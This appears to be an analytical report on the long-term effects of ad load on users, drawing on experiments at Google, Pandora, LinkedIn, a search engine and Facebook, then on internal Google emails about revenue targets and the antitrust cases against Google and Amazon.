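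Cai, Feng and Liaw (2023), in *User Response in Ad Auctions*, work out the theory of an auction of this kind. In their model, each user has a personal click rate, and the ads shown in one round change that rate for the next. They prove that the auction with the highest long-term revenue is a version of Myerson's auction, the standard design for maximising a seller's revenue when bidders' valuations are private. Myerson's auction scores each bid using the distribution of what that advertiser might be willing to pay, and their version also includes the user's current click rate and the future impact of showing the ad. They also show that a much simpler auction, with a separate minimum price for each advertiser, earns at least a fixed fraction of the best possible revenue. The model explains why a seller would want to penalise bad ads, but it doesn't measure how much users learn.

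Google next applied this work to smartphones, where the researchers saw strong learned effects. Over two years, the company cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50%, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both user experience and the business. Google made similar changes on some other websites where it supplied ads. Pressure for ad revenue continued inside the company and led to a dispute in 2019.

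*Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, Gwern's review of experiments on the harm ads do, quotes the conference paper on one step in the mobile ad cut. Google reduced the ad load over ten weeks, adding another 10% of its traffic each week, and compared each weekly cohort's clicks per ad with those of users who still had the old load. Each cohort's clicks per ad jumped immediately because the remaining ads were better on average, then kept rising as people learned that ads were worth looking at. Cohorts that had switched earlier had risen further. The largest increase was about 20%. The staggered launch worked like the ladder that Sadeghi and colleagues describe, since on any one day several cohorts saw the same ads but had been seeing them for different lengths of time.

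According to the paper, the researchers estimated that users would respond well enough to make the long-term change in revenue a net gain. This forecast, based on their measurements of learning, is weaker evidence than they would have had from a holdout, a group of users kept on the old ad load for years.

### What the paper found about visits

The conference paper splits revenue into much the same six factors as the chain given earlier, with tasks in place of sessions. The learning curves concern clicks per ad. According to the passage Gwern quotes, Google's search ad experiments had found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or tasks per user. The researchers suspected this was because Google paid attention to quality. They added in a footnote that experiments on other sites had shown that learning can affect how much people use a site.

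Google found that people became less willing to click ads, but did not detect them leaving or searching for fewer things. Later summaries often blur this difference. One example is a 2022 blog post by Linden, who also told the story of Amazon's pop-ups. *Focus on the Long-term* says that more ads cause people to look at ads less and click on them less, which matches the research, but also that showing more "reduces retention", which goes beyond what Google found.

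The missing result does not show that ads leave visits unchanged, either. Even Bing had trouble detecting effects on visits, and in the lifetime-value example, a few extra departures were enough to cancel a gain in margin. A loss that small could matter to Google without being statistically significant. Pandora, a music streaming service, and Facebook later ran long experiments that measured more directly how ads affect use of a service.

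Gwern tries to calculate the effect on usage. If Google halved its mobile ads and its revenue stayed the same, but clicks per ad rose by only 18%, then something else must have risen by about 69% (1 / (0.5 × 1.18) = 1.69). Gwern assumes that the price per click stayed constant and that the number of users and tasks changed little, and so attributes the rise to queries per task. After some adjustments, Gwern estimates that search activity increased by 50–70%.

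This figure is Gwern's inference, not a finding of the paper, and there is good reason to doubt it. The rise in clicks comes from a single launch, whereas the 50% cut came from several. Suppose there were three equal launches, each removing about 21% of the remaining ads and raising clicks per ad by 20%. Together they would halve the ads and raise clicks per ad by 73%, leaving revenue 14% lower. A 16% rise in the price per click would make up the difference without any extra searches. Such a rise is plausible if advertisers compete harder for fewer places or pay more for clicks from interested users. The published numbers therefore don't show whether people searched more once they saw fewer ads.

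Cookies also make it hard to count the users who leave. A user who deletes a cookie looks the same in the logs as one who has gone to a competitor, and counts as someone new on the next visit. If 20% of cookies disappeared each month, only about half of the original group would remain after three months. Their replacements would have had less time to learn, which pulls the measured effect towards zero. People who use both a phone and a laptop have at least two cookies, so they may see a heavy ad load on one device and a light one on the other.

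Analysts can reduce the first of these problems by counting only cookies that existed before the experiment, as Google still does. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes an experiment that kept users in the same groups for 78 days to capture learning. A person who logged in, logged out or reset a cookie counted as a different user, so Google repeated the analysis using only cookies and user IDs older than the experiment. This keeps newcomers from diluting the result, but it leaves a sample of people who seldom clear their cookies and who may react to ads differently from everyone else.

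## What long experiments on ads found at other services

Google's researchers tracked people by their cookies and detected no learned change in how often they searched. Services whose users log in can follow the same people for years. The internet radio service Pandora, the professional network LinkedIn and Facebook have run long experiments on ads, and their researchers measured how much people used the service as well as how often they clicked. The results seem to conflict. Pandora lost listening time for more than a year after it added ads. Facebook's users spent less time on the service if they saw ads, but did not clearly value it less. At one search engine, people searched more when ads were more prominent.

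### Listeners who left slowly

Pandora offered free music with audio ads and sold an ad-free subscription for $4.99 a month. From June 2014 to April 2016, it gave nine groups of listeners different numbers of ads and kept each person in the same group throughout. Each group contained 1% of Pandora's listeners, and another 10% formed a control group with the usual ads. The nine groups heard three, four or six ad breaks an hour, and each break had one ad, two ads, or alternated between one and two. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for almost 35 million people.

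The heaviest schedule called for 12 ads an hour and the lightest for three, but people heard 5.0 and 2.7, because Pandora could not sell every slot and changed the ads only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The number of ads a person heard therefore depended partly on their habits, so the researchers compared each randomly assigned group's average ad load with its average listening.

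One extra ad an hour, on top of the usual 3.6, reduced listening time in the final month by 2.1%. Listening time fell in nearly a straight line as the number of ads rose, over the whole range tested. About 18% of the loss came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora, 42% from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from people who no longer listened at all. The chance that someone had left, which Pandora defines as two months without listening, rose by 0.34 percentage points. About 53% of the people in the experiment had left by the end anyway, so only a very large test could have detected this increase.

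The effect of extra ads on listening grew until it mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. Having 1% more ads reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first month and 0.07% by the end. One extra ad an hour is an increase of 28%, so a month-long test would have shown a loss of about 0.6% instead of 2%. Goli and colleagues suggest that the effect grew slowly because people need time to notice a change in ads and because listening is a habit, which changes gradually.

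Even the full loss was small compared with the increase in ads. People on the heaviest schedule heard 84% more ads an hour than those on the lightest and listened for 4.5% less time, so they still heard about 75% more ads overall. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a short-term gain in ad revenue turns into a long-term loss. It does not rule this out either, because giving everyone the heavy schedule would have required Pandora to sell far more ads, probably at lower prices. The researchers' agreement with Pandora did not allow them to publish a full comparison of costs and benefits.

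Some listeners paid to avoid the ads. Each extra ad an hour raised the share of paying subscribers at the end of the experiment by 0.14 percentage points, which brought in about 0.7 cents a month per listener. More than two people left for each one who subscribed. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the share who left rose by 0.33 points and the share who subscribed by 0.09. Among people over 55 the two increases were almost equal, though the estimate of departures in this smaller group is imprecise.

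*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025) uses a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening again took over a year to settle, while subscriptions settled in less than six months. If Pandora had judged a heavier ad load after half a year, it would have seen the whole gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

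### What listening records would have suggested

Experiments like this are expensive, so Goli and colleagues checked whether Pandora could have learned the same from its ordinary records. They took the 18 million people in the control group, who all had the same ad schedule. Some still heard more ads than others because advertisers wanted to reach them more. The researchers then tried several standard ways of estimating what one extra ad an hour does to listening time:

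| Method | Estimated change in listening time |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and past behaviour | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand by age group and city | −11.5% |

The adjustments meant to remove the bias made it worse. One likely cause is that Pandora limits how often a person hears the same ad. People who listen all day use up the ads available to them and then get fewer per hour. Heavy listening is therefore associated with a low ad load, which makes ads appear to drive people away more than they do.

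For subscriptions, the listening records even gave the wrong sign. They suggested that an extra ad an hour lowered the share of subscribers by about 0.1 percentage points, when it actually raised it by 0.14. An analyst could easily have explained the wrong result by saying that people who dislike the free service never grow attached enough to pay for it. A month-long test would have understated the loss of listening by a factor of three, while the records overstated it by a factor of 1.7 to 5.5.

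### A smaller delayed effect on LinkedIn

LinkedIn's feed mixes ads with posts from a member's contacts, and a setting controls the minimum gap between ads. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied this gap in the mobile app. The normal setting was 6, and each group of about a million members got a fixed setting between 3 and 9 for about three months. To isolate learning, the researchers adapted Google's cookie-day comparison, using members' accounts instead of cookies and a pool of about 50 million members.

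More ads raised revenue and immediately reduced clicks per ad and activity in the feed. Over the three months, members with more ads became even less willing to click, while members with fewer ads became more willing. These learned changes were statistically significant but much smaller than the immediate ones. The total number of interactions with posts did not measurably change further, but the number of people who interacted at all changed somewhat, probably because of less active members.

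At Pandora, by contrast, about two-thirds of the effect came after the first month. The difference is partly due to what the researchers measured. Clicks per ad have a large primary effect, an automatic drop that makes the learned part look small, whereas listening time has no such drop. The LinkedIn study was also short, and most of the long-term effects were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported them. Pandora's researchers would also have seen only part of their effect after three months.

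Daily users of LinkedIn quickly settled at a new click rate. Members who had not visited in the month before took longer but eventually caught up. This suggests that learning depends on how many ads people have seen rather than how many days have passed. A service with many occasional visitors may therefore need a longer test than one with mostly daily users.

### Search ads that brought people back

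Economists have long disagreed about whether ads are a burden people accept in exchange for free content or a source of useful information. Search ads are a good test because they relate to what the user has just searched for. In *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, Sahni and Zhang (2020) analysed an experiment on 3.3 million users of a large US search engine. The engine scores every ad and places those above a threshold in the main column with the organic results. For two months in 2017, it raised the threshold for half the users. This moved 17% of the main-column ads to the side of the page, according to Kinni (2024), in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*, an article from Stanford's business school.

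In Sahni and Zhang's 2020 draft, people with less prominent ads used the search engine less. Users with the normal page, which had 20% more ads in the main column, made 2.47% more searches and had more sessions. The normal page also earned an estimated 4.3% to 14.6% more revenue.

People can search more because they haven't found what they want, as happened with Bing's ranking bug, but Sahni and Zhang give several reasons to think that this wasn't the cause here. The difference in searches lasted after the two months ended, when both groups saw the same pages and extra ads could no longer get in the way. It was larger among people who had earlier used the engine to look for a competitor, who could most easily have left. The increase in searches also came at least a day after the increase in ad clicks, whereas someone who can't find an answer usually tries again straight away. The rise in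 sessions also counts against frustration, since worse results led people to visit less in the 2011 experiment.

Sahni and Zhang explain the result by arguing that ads show users good new websites that the organic results miss. A search engine ranks websites largely on evidence that their owners cannot easily fake, such as links from other sites and past clicks. This evidence takes time to build up, so a good new site starts with a low rank. Its owner, however, knows that visitors are likely to buy, and so can afford to pay for an ad. Users who find the site through the ad then expect the search engine to be useful next time.

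Several patterns fit this account. More prominent ads increased traffic to the newest tenth of websites by 10%. They increased searching most where the organic results were weak, either because people had seldom clicked them or because they all led to the same site. The effect was also larger in states where more local businesses had websites, especially recent websites. The comparison between states is the weakest evidence, because states differ in many other ways and nobody assigned users to them at random.

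The analysis excludes frequent users because an error in the assignment code spoiled their randomisation. These users account for many searches and have had the most time to form an opinion of the ads. The remaining users searched only occasionally. On LinkedIn, occasional users took the longest to react, so two months may not have been enough to show how they would eventually respond here.

The figure of 2.47% is also uncertain. Search activity varied so much between people that its standard deviation was about 36 times the average. By the formula given earlier, a simple comparison of averages would need about 33 million people in each group to detect such a difference reliably, roughly 20 times as many as took part. The similar pattern across different users and queries is therefore stronger evidence than the exact figure. The finding also applies only to the ads just above the normal threshold.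 People might value these and still dislike the ones the engine would add next.

### Less time on Facebook, similar value

Since 2013 Facebook has kept a holdout of users who see almost no ads. It assigns people to this group at random when they open an account, and in 2022 the group contained 0.5% of all users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from the holdout. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States. Some of the offers were carried out, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then estimated how much they would have to pay for half of the users to accept.

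In the week before the survey, users with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those without. But the median price was $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads draw people to other sites, which reduces their time on Facebook without making Facebook less valuable to them. They conclude that either ads do users little harm or useful ads make up for annoying ones.

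The data are also compatible with moderate harm. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25. If ads had reduced Facebook's value by 9.4%, the same proportion as time spent, the loss would have been $3.00, just inside the interval. The study therefore makes a large loss for the typical user unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. A median also reveals little about a minority who might strongly dislike ads.

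Another difficulty is that the survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days. If ads had driven some users away for good, the survey would have missed the people they harmed most. In slides with the same title as the paper, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this objection by pointing out that people with and without ads had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time. If ads made users leave year after year, the group with ads should contain fewer long-standing members.

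This is good evidence against a steady loss of users, but it would not reveal an early one. If ads drove away 5% of new users within weeks of joining, every year's intake would shrink by the same proportion and the mix of old and new members would look normal. If those 5% were the people who valued Facebook least, the median among the rest would equal the original 52.5th percentile. In the slides, 19% of valuations are below $5 and 24% are above $100. With so wide a spread, this shift could raise the median by a few dollars, enough to hide the kind of loss the study was meant to detect. Meta, Facebook's owner, could check directly by counting how many people from each group were still active.

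Four of the study's seven authors worked for Meta and had a financial interest in it. A fifth had worked there during the research, and the other two had previously received unrestricted gifts from it. Governments have proposed or passed several laws restricting targeted ads, so Meta benefits from evidence that ads do not harm users. The design limits how far this interest could have influenced the result, because Facebook created the holdout years earlier to monitor its systems and chose its members at random. But nobody outside the company can repeat the survey or count the missing users without Meta's help. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), the journal version, used a sample of 53,083 and again found no significant difference.

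### What an annoying ad costs

*The Cost of Annoying Ads* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2013) compared good ads with bad ones, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They first had 141 workers rate 144 ads, half of them animated and half still versions of the same ads. The 21 most annoying were all animated, and the 24 least annoying were all still. Workers complained most about movement and distraction, and some suspected that ads that looked cheaply made were scams.

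In a second experiment, 1,223 workers sorted emails for a small payment per email and could stop whenever they liked. Beside each email they saw two of the most annoying ads, two of the least annoying ads, or no ads. Workers with the least annoying ads viewed about 19% more emails than those with the most annoying ads, and workers with no ads viewed about 25% more. The difference between the least annoying ads and no ads was not statistically significant. Workers with the most annoying ads also sorted emails less accurately.

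Goldstein and colleagues varied the pay at random too, which allowed them to express the annoyance in money. A raise of 0.2 cents per email led workers to view 16.58 more emails, and removing the annoying ads led them to view 12.68 more. The annoying ads therefore cancelled out a raise of:

0.2 × 12.68 / 16.58 = 0.153 cents per email, or $1.53 per thousand emails

By the same method, annoying ads cost $1.15 per thousand emails compared with good ads, and good ads cost $0.38 compared with none. Goldstein and colleagues note that a publisher might earn less than this from showing annoying ads. But each email came with two ads, so the cost per thousand ads is half as much. The experiment also covered only one task, so it measured immediate irritation and not what people learn over months.

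### Why the results differ

| Service | Ads compared | Time with the ads | Effect of more ads on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora | 2.7 to 5.0 audio ads an hour | Up to 21 months | 2.1% less listening per extra hourly ad |
| LinkedIn | Wider or narrower gaps in the feed | About 3 months | Less activity at once, little further change |
| US search engine | 20% more ads in the main column | Up to 2 months | 2.47% more searches |
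| Facebook | Normal ads or almost none | Up to 9 years | 9.4% less time |
| Email sorting | Good ads or none | One task | No significant difference |

Pandora's and Facebook's results are more alike than they first appear. If Pandora's straight-line trend holds down to zero ads, its usual ad load reduced listening by about 7%, while Facebook's reduced time spent by 9.4%. The comparison is rough because no group at Pandora heard fewer than 2.7 ads an hour. The two teams reached different conclusions partly because only Facebook's researchers asked users what the service was worth to them.

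People may use a service less because they are dissatisfied and visit less often, or because an ad cut a visit short by sending them somewhere they wanted to go, such as a shop. At Pandora, more than four-fifths of the drop in listening came from people who listened on fewer days or left the service, so dissatisfaction is the more likely explanation. The same breakdown for Facebook would help show whether its ads cut visits short or put people off visiting.

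Ads can also affect people who never see them. If ads make Facebook's users post less, their friends in the holdout have less to read, and the difference between the groups understates the harm. Gwern tried to capture such effects on a personal website in 2017 by randomising two-day periods instead of readers. For more than nine months, the site had a banner ad in some periods and none in others. Gwern estimated that showing the ad to every visitor would reduce traffic by 14%, possibly because readers shared fewer links. This estimate comes from one small site. It also depends on statistical corrections, because about 60% of visitors used ad blockers and a time-zone mistake showed ads to some readers on ad-free days.

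The quality of the ads probably explains much of the difference between search and radio. A search ad responds to the user's query and is easy to look past. Pandora sold its ads by characteristics such as age, sex and city, and listeners had to wait for them to finish. The workers in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment tolerated good ads almost as well as no ads, and Google's users became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads they had seen before. The search engine in Sahni and Zhang's experiment moved only ads that had already passed its quality threshold, so their result does not extend to poor ads.

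The starting ad load affects what an experiment finds. A company that tests carefully will already have removed the ads that obviously drove users away, so an experiment near that load should find small effects, even if a much heavier load would do serious damage. Google could profit from halving its mobile ads because it started from a load that was too high. Facebook's researchers compared normal ads with almost none and warn that their result may not hold at other levels. Pandora tested the widest range of intermediate loads and found no point where listeners suddenly lost patience, but none of them heard much more than five ads an hour.

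How much people change their behaviour also depends on what else they could use. The workers in Goldstein and colleagues' study could switch to another job at once, whereas someone who leaves Facebook may lose touch with friends. A small reaction on Facebook is therefore weaker evidence that ads do no harm. Easy switching strengthens whatever effect the ads have, good or bad, so it is informative that the users most likely to leave the search engine increased their use the most.

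Goldstein and colleagues also developed a mathematical model of how the speed of switching affects a publisher's choices. Let u be what a user gets from the service, meaning the value of its content minus the annoyance of its ads, and let u* be what rivals offer. The publisher's market share x then changes at the rate:

λ × (u − u*) × x × (1 − x)

Here λ is the speed at which people switch. The publisher earns a profit π(u) per unit of market share, and this profit falls as the service becomes better for users, because better content costs money and fewer ads earn less. If the interest rate is r, the most profitable market share in the long run is:

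x* = 1 − (r / λ) × k

The factor k is the proportional fall in profit for each small improvement in what users get, measured at the rivals' level. Suppose r × k / λ is 0.2, so the publisher ends up with 80% of the market. If people switched half as fast, r × k / λ would double to 0.4 and the publisher would end up with 60%. If they switched at a fifth of the original speed, it would reach 1 and the publisher's share would shrink towards zero. The publisher would then make the most money by letting the service decline, because the extra ads bring in money immediately and the users take years to leave.

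## Revenue targets and captive users: evidence from the Google and Amazon cases

In Goldstein and colleagues' model, one publisher weighs extra ad income now against the users it will lose later. Large companies split that decision between teams. The team that sells ads sees the benefit of a heavier ad load within days, while another team is responsible for the users who leave over the following months. And if users have no better alternative, few of them leave, so the company loses little by annoying them. In either case, a company may follow the short-term measure even though its own staff see the problem.

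Most of the public evidence comes from two American lawsuits. In 2020 the Department of Justice sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search, and the 2023 trial made public the kind of emails and internal studies that companies rarely publish. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a competition case against Amazon in 2023. Lawyers chose the Google emails to help win their case, so the emails may not be representative, and the claims against Amazon have not yet gone to trial.

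### One team for price, another for quantity

In the first week of February 2019, Ben Gomes, Google's head of search, and two senior colleagues, Nick Fox and Shashi Thakur, argued by email about who was responsible for growth. The thread, *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019), later became a trial exhibit.

The argument started when finance staff asked for a few million more daily users on desktop computers in Germany and the United States, about 0.2% of the headline target of 1.85 billion. Thakur refused to promise the increase because nothing the search team could change in the product would move the number of daily users so precisely. The ads team, by contrast, could adjust a model until revenue reached the promised figure.

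Fox compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The ads team was responsible for price (what each query earned) and the search team for quantity (the users, sessions and queries in the revenue chain given earlier). Fox thought the ads staff resented this arrangement because they were doing all they could on price and felt that the search team was not doing enough on quantity. Fox agreed that quantity was not the search team's focus, but thought its approach had served Google well.

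Dividing the work like this can hide the harm ads do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change immediately raises revenue per query by 4% but leads people to make 5% fewer queries over the following year. The company ends up with 1.2% less revenue (1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988). The ads team still beats its target, while the search team misses its own by 5% for no obvious reason, because the ads team's test ended long before most of the loss appeared. Managers may then press the search team for more queries, although showing fewer ads would be the better remedy.

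Fox saw both strong revenue growth and "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries" as results of the ads team's approach. On such a page, a user would have to scroll past two and a half screens of ads to reach the first organic result. The remark shows that a senior executive regarded the quantity of ads as a side effect of how the ads team worked. It does not show that Google had undone its earlier halving of mobile ad load, because Fox did not say how many queries were affected. According to Fox, the team generally looked for changes that raised revenue and left the user's experience unchanged. Many such changes can still add up to harm if each one makes the page worse by too little for a test to detect.

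### A target that rewarded extra searches

Google's company goals for 2019 included a 2% rise in commercial queries, which are searches by people who may want to buy something. Thakur objected that helping people finish a task efficiently can reduce queries in the short term but brings more use, and so more queries, in the long term. A team with a one-year query target would have a reason to put off such improvements.

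Thakur explained this by comparing search to a shopping mall. Each task is a visit to a store, each query is a product the shopper looks at, and each ad click is a purchase. The search team wanted people to return to the mall often and finish each errand quickly. An efficient visit may involve fewer products and purchases, but a shopper who has a good experience comes back for other things. Thakur therefore wanted to count tasks, which Google calls journeys, per daily user. Kohavi and colleagues had reached nearly the same conclusion at Bing, after a bug made results worse and raised both queries and revenue.

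On the evening of 4 February, the 2% figure was removed from the published goals for an unrelated reason, a colleague's fear that it might leak and raise investors' expectations. The next day, Fox asked why the team had moved away from the target and said that Jerry Dischler, an ads executive, was unhappy about the change.

In the same email, Fox suggested a way to keep a growth target. The team could pursue changes that added queries, such as reminding people of a purchase they had been considering, and not count the queries it lost by making searches more efficient. The target would then have stopped penalising the team for more efficient searches, but would not have rewarded it for them. Thakur replied that the two kinds of change counteract each other, since they affect the same product and the same users.

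### The code yellow

On the same day, 5 February, Dischler and a colleague declared a "code yellow" for search revenue, Google's term for an internal emergency. The announcement appears in *search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019). They gave three reasons for the weak revenue: queries were well below forecast, especially on desktop; the ads team was launching its revenue-raising changes slightly later than the year before; and some advertisers and industries were spending less. Darin Fisher, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, suspected that Microsoft's browser, Edge, was causing much of the shortfall in queries.

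The emergency would end when revenue had met the forecast for at least a week and the planned launches were on track. Neither condition measured whether users were better off. Dischler asked the recipients to keep the message to a small group, partly because Google prided itself on not making its teams worry about revenue.

In an emailed reply to Fox and Thakur early the next morning, Gomes supported growth in queries and users but thought the search team was "getting too close to the money". The team could help investigate a loss of queries, but not a loss of revenue. Gomes also worried that "growth is all we are thinking about", when Google needed to keep its users for the long run.

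The emergency lasted seven weeks, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, a Bloomberg report on the trial. Google assigned engineers from search and Chrome to find out why queries had slowed. Afterwards Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, praised their work but warned Gomes that queries were still weak and that increasing them would need "drastic steps".

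Gomes drafted an angry answer, pointing out that the team could easily raise the number of queries for a while by harming users, for example by turning off spelling correction or improvements to the ranking. He showed the draft to other executives but never sent it to Raghavan, and testified that these were examples of things Google would never do. The draft shows that Gomes, the head of search, knew the target could reward bad results, but it is not evidence that Google worsened its results on purpose.

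Gomes also testified, "I did not care for queries as a metric," because a better search engine should help people find answers quickly. Gomes and Raghavan met and agreed to replace the number of queries with a measure based on groups of queries, probably a version of the journeys that Thakur had proposed. If the system groups queries correctly, three failed attempts at one task count once, so repeated failures no longer raise the total. The staff who saw the flaw in the target got it changed. About a year later, Gomes left the job, and Raghavan went on to run both search and advertising.

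The pressure continued after the emergency. In *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), a thread from late April and early May, the executives discussed undoing a change to Chrome's address bar that had been live for seven months and had reduced searches. Anil Sabharwal, who led Chrome, wrote that everyone agreed the older version was worse for users. When Google restored the older version for some people as an experiment, a few noticed and reported it as a bug.

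Sabharwal offered other ways to raise queries and warned against short-term gains that would "hurt us a lot more in the long term", because many small improvements together kept people using Chrome. Fox agreed that the newer version was better but doubted that it mattered much to people's overall experience of the browser. Dischler asked, "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?", and warned that if Google missed its plan, the sales staff would miss their quota for the second quarter running and the share price would fall. Dischler asked whether to reconsider the reversal, but disliked the idea of telling staff that they were doing it because the ads team needed revenue.

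The thread ends without a decision, so it doesn't show what the pressure led to. Sabharwal also attributed part of the shortfall in queries to a poor forecast. So even if nothing had gone wrong with a product, a forecast that was too high could have led Google to make it worse.

Google responded publicly to the emails by saying that neither its ads systems nor the ads on a page affect the organic results. This does not contradict anything in the emails, because it does not address how many ads appear above those results or how Chrome steers people towards a search.

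### What lower quality cost Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. Paragraph 134 of his opinion describes a 2020 study in which Google weakened important parts of its ranking system for about three months, lowering quality by one point on IS, its internal scale. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point, or half as much as the study did. Global search revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99%. Mehta concluded that Google could make its search engine significantly worse without losing significant revenue.

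At the revenue Alphabet reported for the third quarter of 2026, the same percentages would mean a loss of between $418 million and $627 million a quarter. Google therefore has a financial reason to keep its quality up, but a change to the ads that raised revenue by 1% would make up for the whole loss.

Nayak cautioned that the relationship might not be linear. If it were, Google would lose between 3.3% and 5% after a five-point cut. But it might lose many more people once its results fell below some level. The study tested one moderate reduction, so it doesn't show where that level might be.

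Three months is long enough to see some users leave, but probably not all who eventually will. Sigerson and colleagues report that half the effect on social media use appears in about a month. If search habits changed at the same speed, the effect would reach 88% of its final size by the end of a three-month test but average only 58% over the whole test. If Google's published figures are averages, the eventual loss would be between 1.1% and 1.7%. Pandora's listeners reacted more slowly, and the final effect of ads was about three and a half times the effect in the first month. Multiplying Google's figures by three and a half gives a loss of only 2.3% to 3.5%, and that multiplier is probably too high because Google's test ran for three months rather than one.

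These calculations assume that revenue changes in proportion to use, but the Bing bug showed that worse results can raise revenue from the people who stay. If Google's users made 3% fewer visits and each visit earned 2% more, revenue would fall by just 1.1%. The court's finding gives only the change in revenue, so it doesn't rule out a larger fall in visits.

A temporary study also leaves out how rivals would respond. If Google made its results permanently worse, competitors could advertise the difference, and people who had switched could recommend the alternative to their friends. Mehta's conclusion is sound for a moderate fall in quality over a few months, but less certain for a permanent one.

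### When retention stops registering harm

Measuring for longer does not solve the problem if users can't easily leave. The lifetime-value formula from the start of the report, m / (1 − r), shows why. Suppose a service loses 2% of its users each month, and a heavier ad load raises its margin per user by 3% but annoys enough people to raise departures by 5%, from 2% to 2.1% a month. A user's value then falls from 50m to about 49m (1.03m / 0.021), so the company does better without the extra ads.

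If only one in five of the people who would have left has a good alternative, departures rise by 1%, to 2.02% a month, and a user's value rises to 51m. The ads are just as annoying as before, and more people have to put up with them. Even a perfect ten-year experiment would support the change, because it would correctly measure the company's profit. Retention reflects users' benefit only to the extent that dissatisfied users can leave.

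It is disputed how captive Google's users are. In 2020 Google estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its iPhone queries if Apple made another search engine the default. This suggests that most people would use whatever came with the phone, and that they would stay through a modest fall in Google's quality as long as it remained the default. But the court cited a statement in which Google recognised that people who don't find what they need will look elsewhere. In the same statement, Google said that when it changes its search engine, it does not consider whether users will go to any specific rival.

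The opposing view is that people stay with Google because it is better. *A Critical Analysis of the Google Search Antitrust Decision*, a white paper from the US research centre ICLE, attributes Bing's small share to its lower quality. The court had found that about half of US queries pass through the defaults Google pays for. ICLE argues that this does not show the payments caused people to use Google, because those people might all have chosen it anyway.

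Windows computers provide evidence for both sides. They come with Edge as the browser and Bing as its search engine, yet Google handles 80% of searches on them, mostly through Chrome, which people have to install. This suggests that many users do switch when they want something else. But among those who keep Edge, Bing has about 80% of searches. That share is hard to explain by quality alone, since the court found that Bing's quality on desktop computers was close to Google's. People who choose Edge may like Microsoft's products, but Mehta doubted that this could explain the whole share.

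The 2020 study doesn't settle the dispute. Revenue may have held up because people were too set in their habits to leave, or because Google was still the best search engine after losing one point. In the second case users would be choosing sensibly, but they would still be worse off than before, and revenue would hardly fall.

### Irrelevant ads on Amazon

In its September 2023 complaint against Amazon, the FTC alleges that the company replaced relevant search results with paid ads and knowingly showed more ads that had little to do with the shopper's search. According to the FTC, staff called these ads "defects", and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them because they would increase advertising profit.

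At Bing, a bug that worsened organic results led some people to click on ads. If the allegation against Amazon is true, worse results there also increase demand for advertising, because a seller whose product an ad has pushed down the page has a reason to buy an ad to move it back up. Amazon would then earn more as its search got worse, provided that shoppers kept coming. In Linden's story, by contrast, Amazon removed its pop-up ads once staff had shown that they hurt customers and revenue. Amazon was smaller then, and its customers may have been quicker to shop elsewhere.

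Amazon denies breaking the law. It has also defended the quality of its ads, though in reply to a different lawsuit. On 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 states accused it of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360, *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*). In *Amazon’s response to the FTC’s lawsuit regarding Sponsored Ads* (Amazon, 2026), the company says it "meaningfully improved ad relevancy". It also says the conversion rate of its search ads rose by 24% between 2021 and 2025, while the average price per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024.

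A conversion rate normally means the share of clicks that lead to a purchase. It could rise because the ads became more relevant, but it would also rise if shoppers had learned to ignore irrelevant ads, or if the product they wanted now appeared mainly as an ad. A better test of relevance would be to have people judge how well all the ads on a page match the search, including the ones that nobody clicks.

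Judge John Chun in Seattle will hear the FTC's 2023 case against Amazon without a jury. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides filed their last main pretrial answers on 25 November 2026 and that replies are due on 23 December. The trial is set for 29 March 2027, although the two sides have argued over whether to postpone it, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. The pretrial dispute centres on rules that the FTC says raised prices by more than $11 billion a year, so the claim about irrelevant ads may get less attention. At the end of November, it was still undecided how much of the case would reach trial.

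### AI assistants and the appeals

If captivity is the problem, new competitors should help. By the remedies stage of the Google case, chat assistants had become possible competitors. Mehta ruled in September 2025 that they threatened ordinary search engines, because an assistant connected to a search engine can answer many of the same questions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that December, repeated this view but added that the two products are not completely interchangeable, since each has uses the other lacks.

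The remedies therefore cover makers of assistants as well as makers of search engines. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine. It must share some data about its search index and its users with qualified competitors, and supply them with search results and text ads. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or to ban it from paying for default placement.

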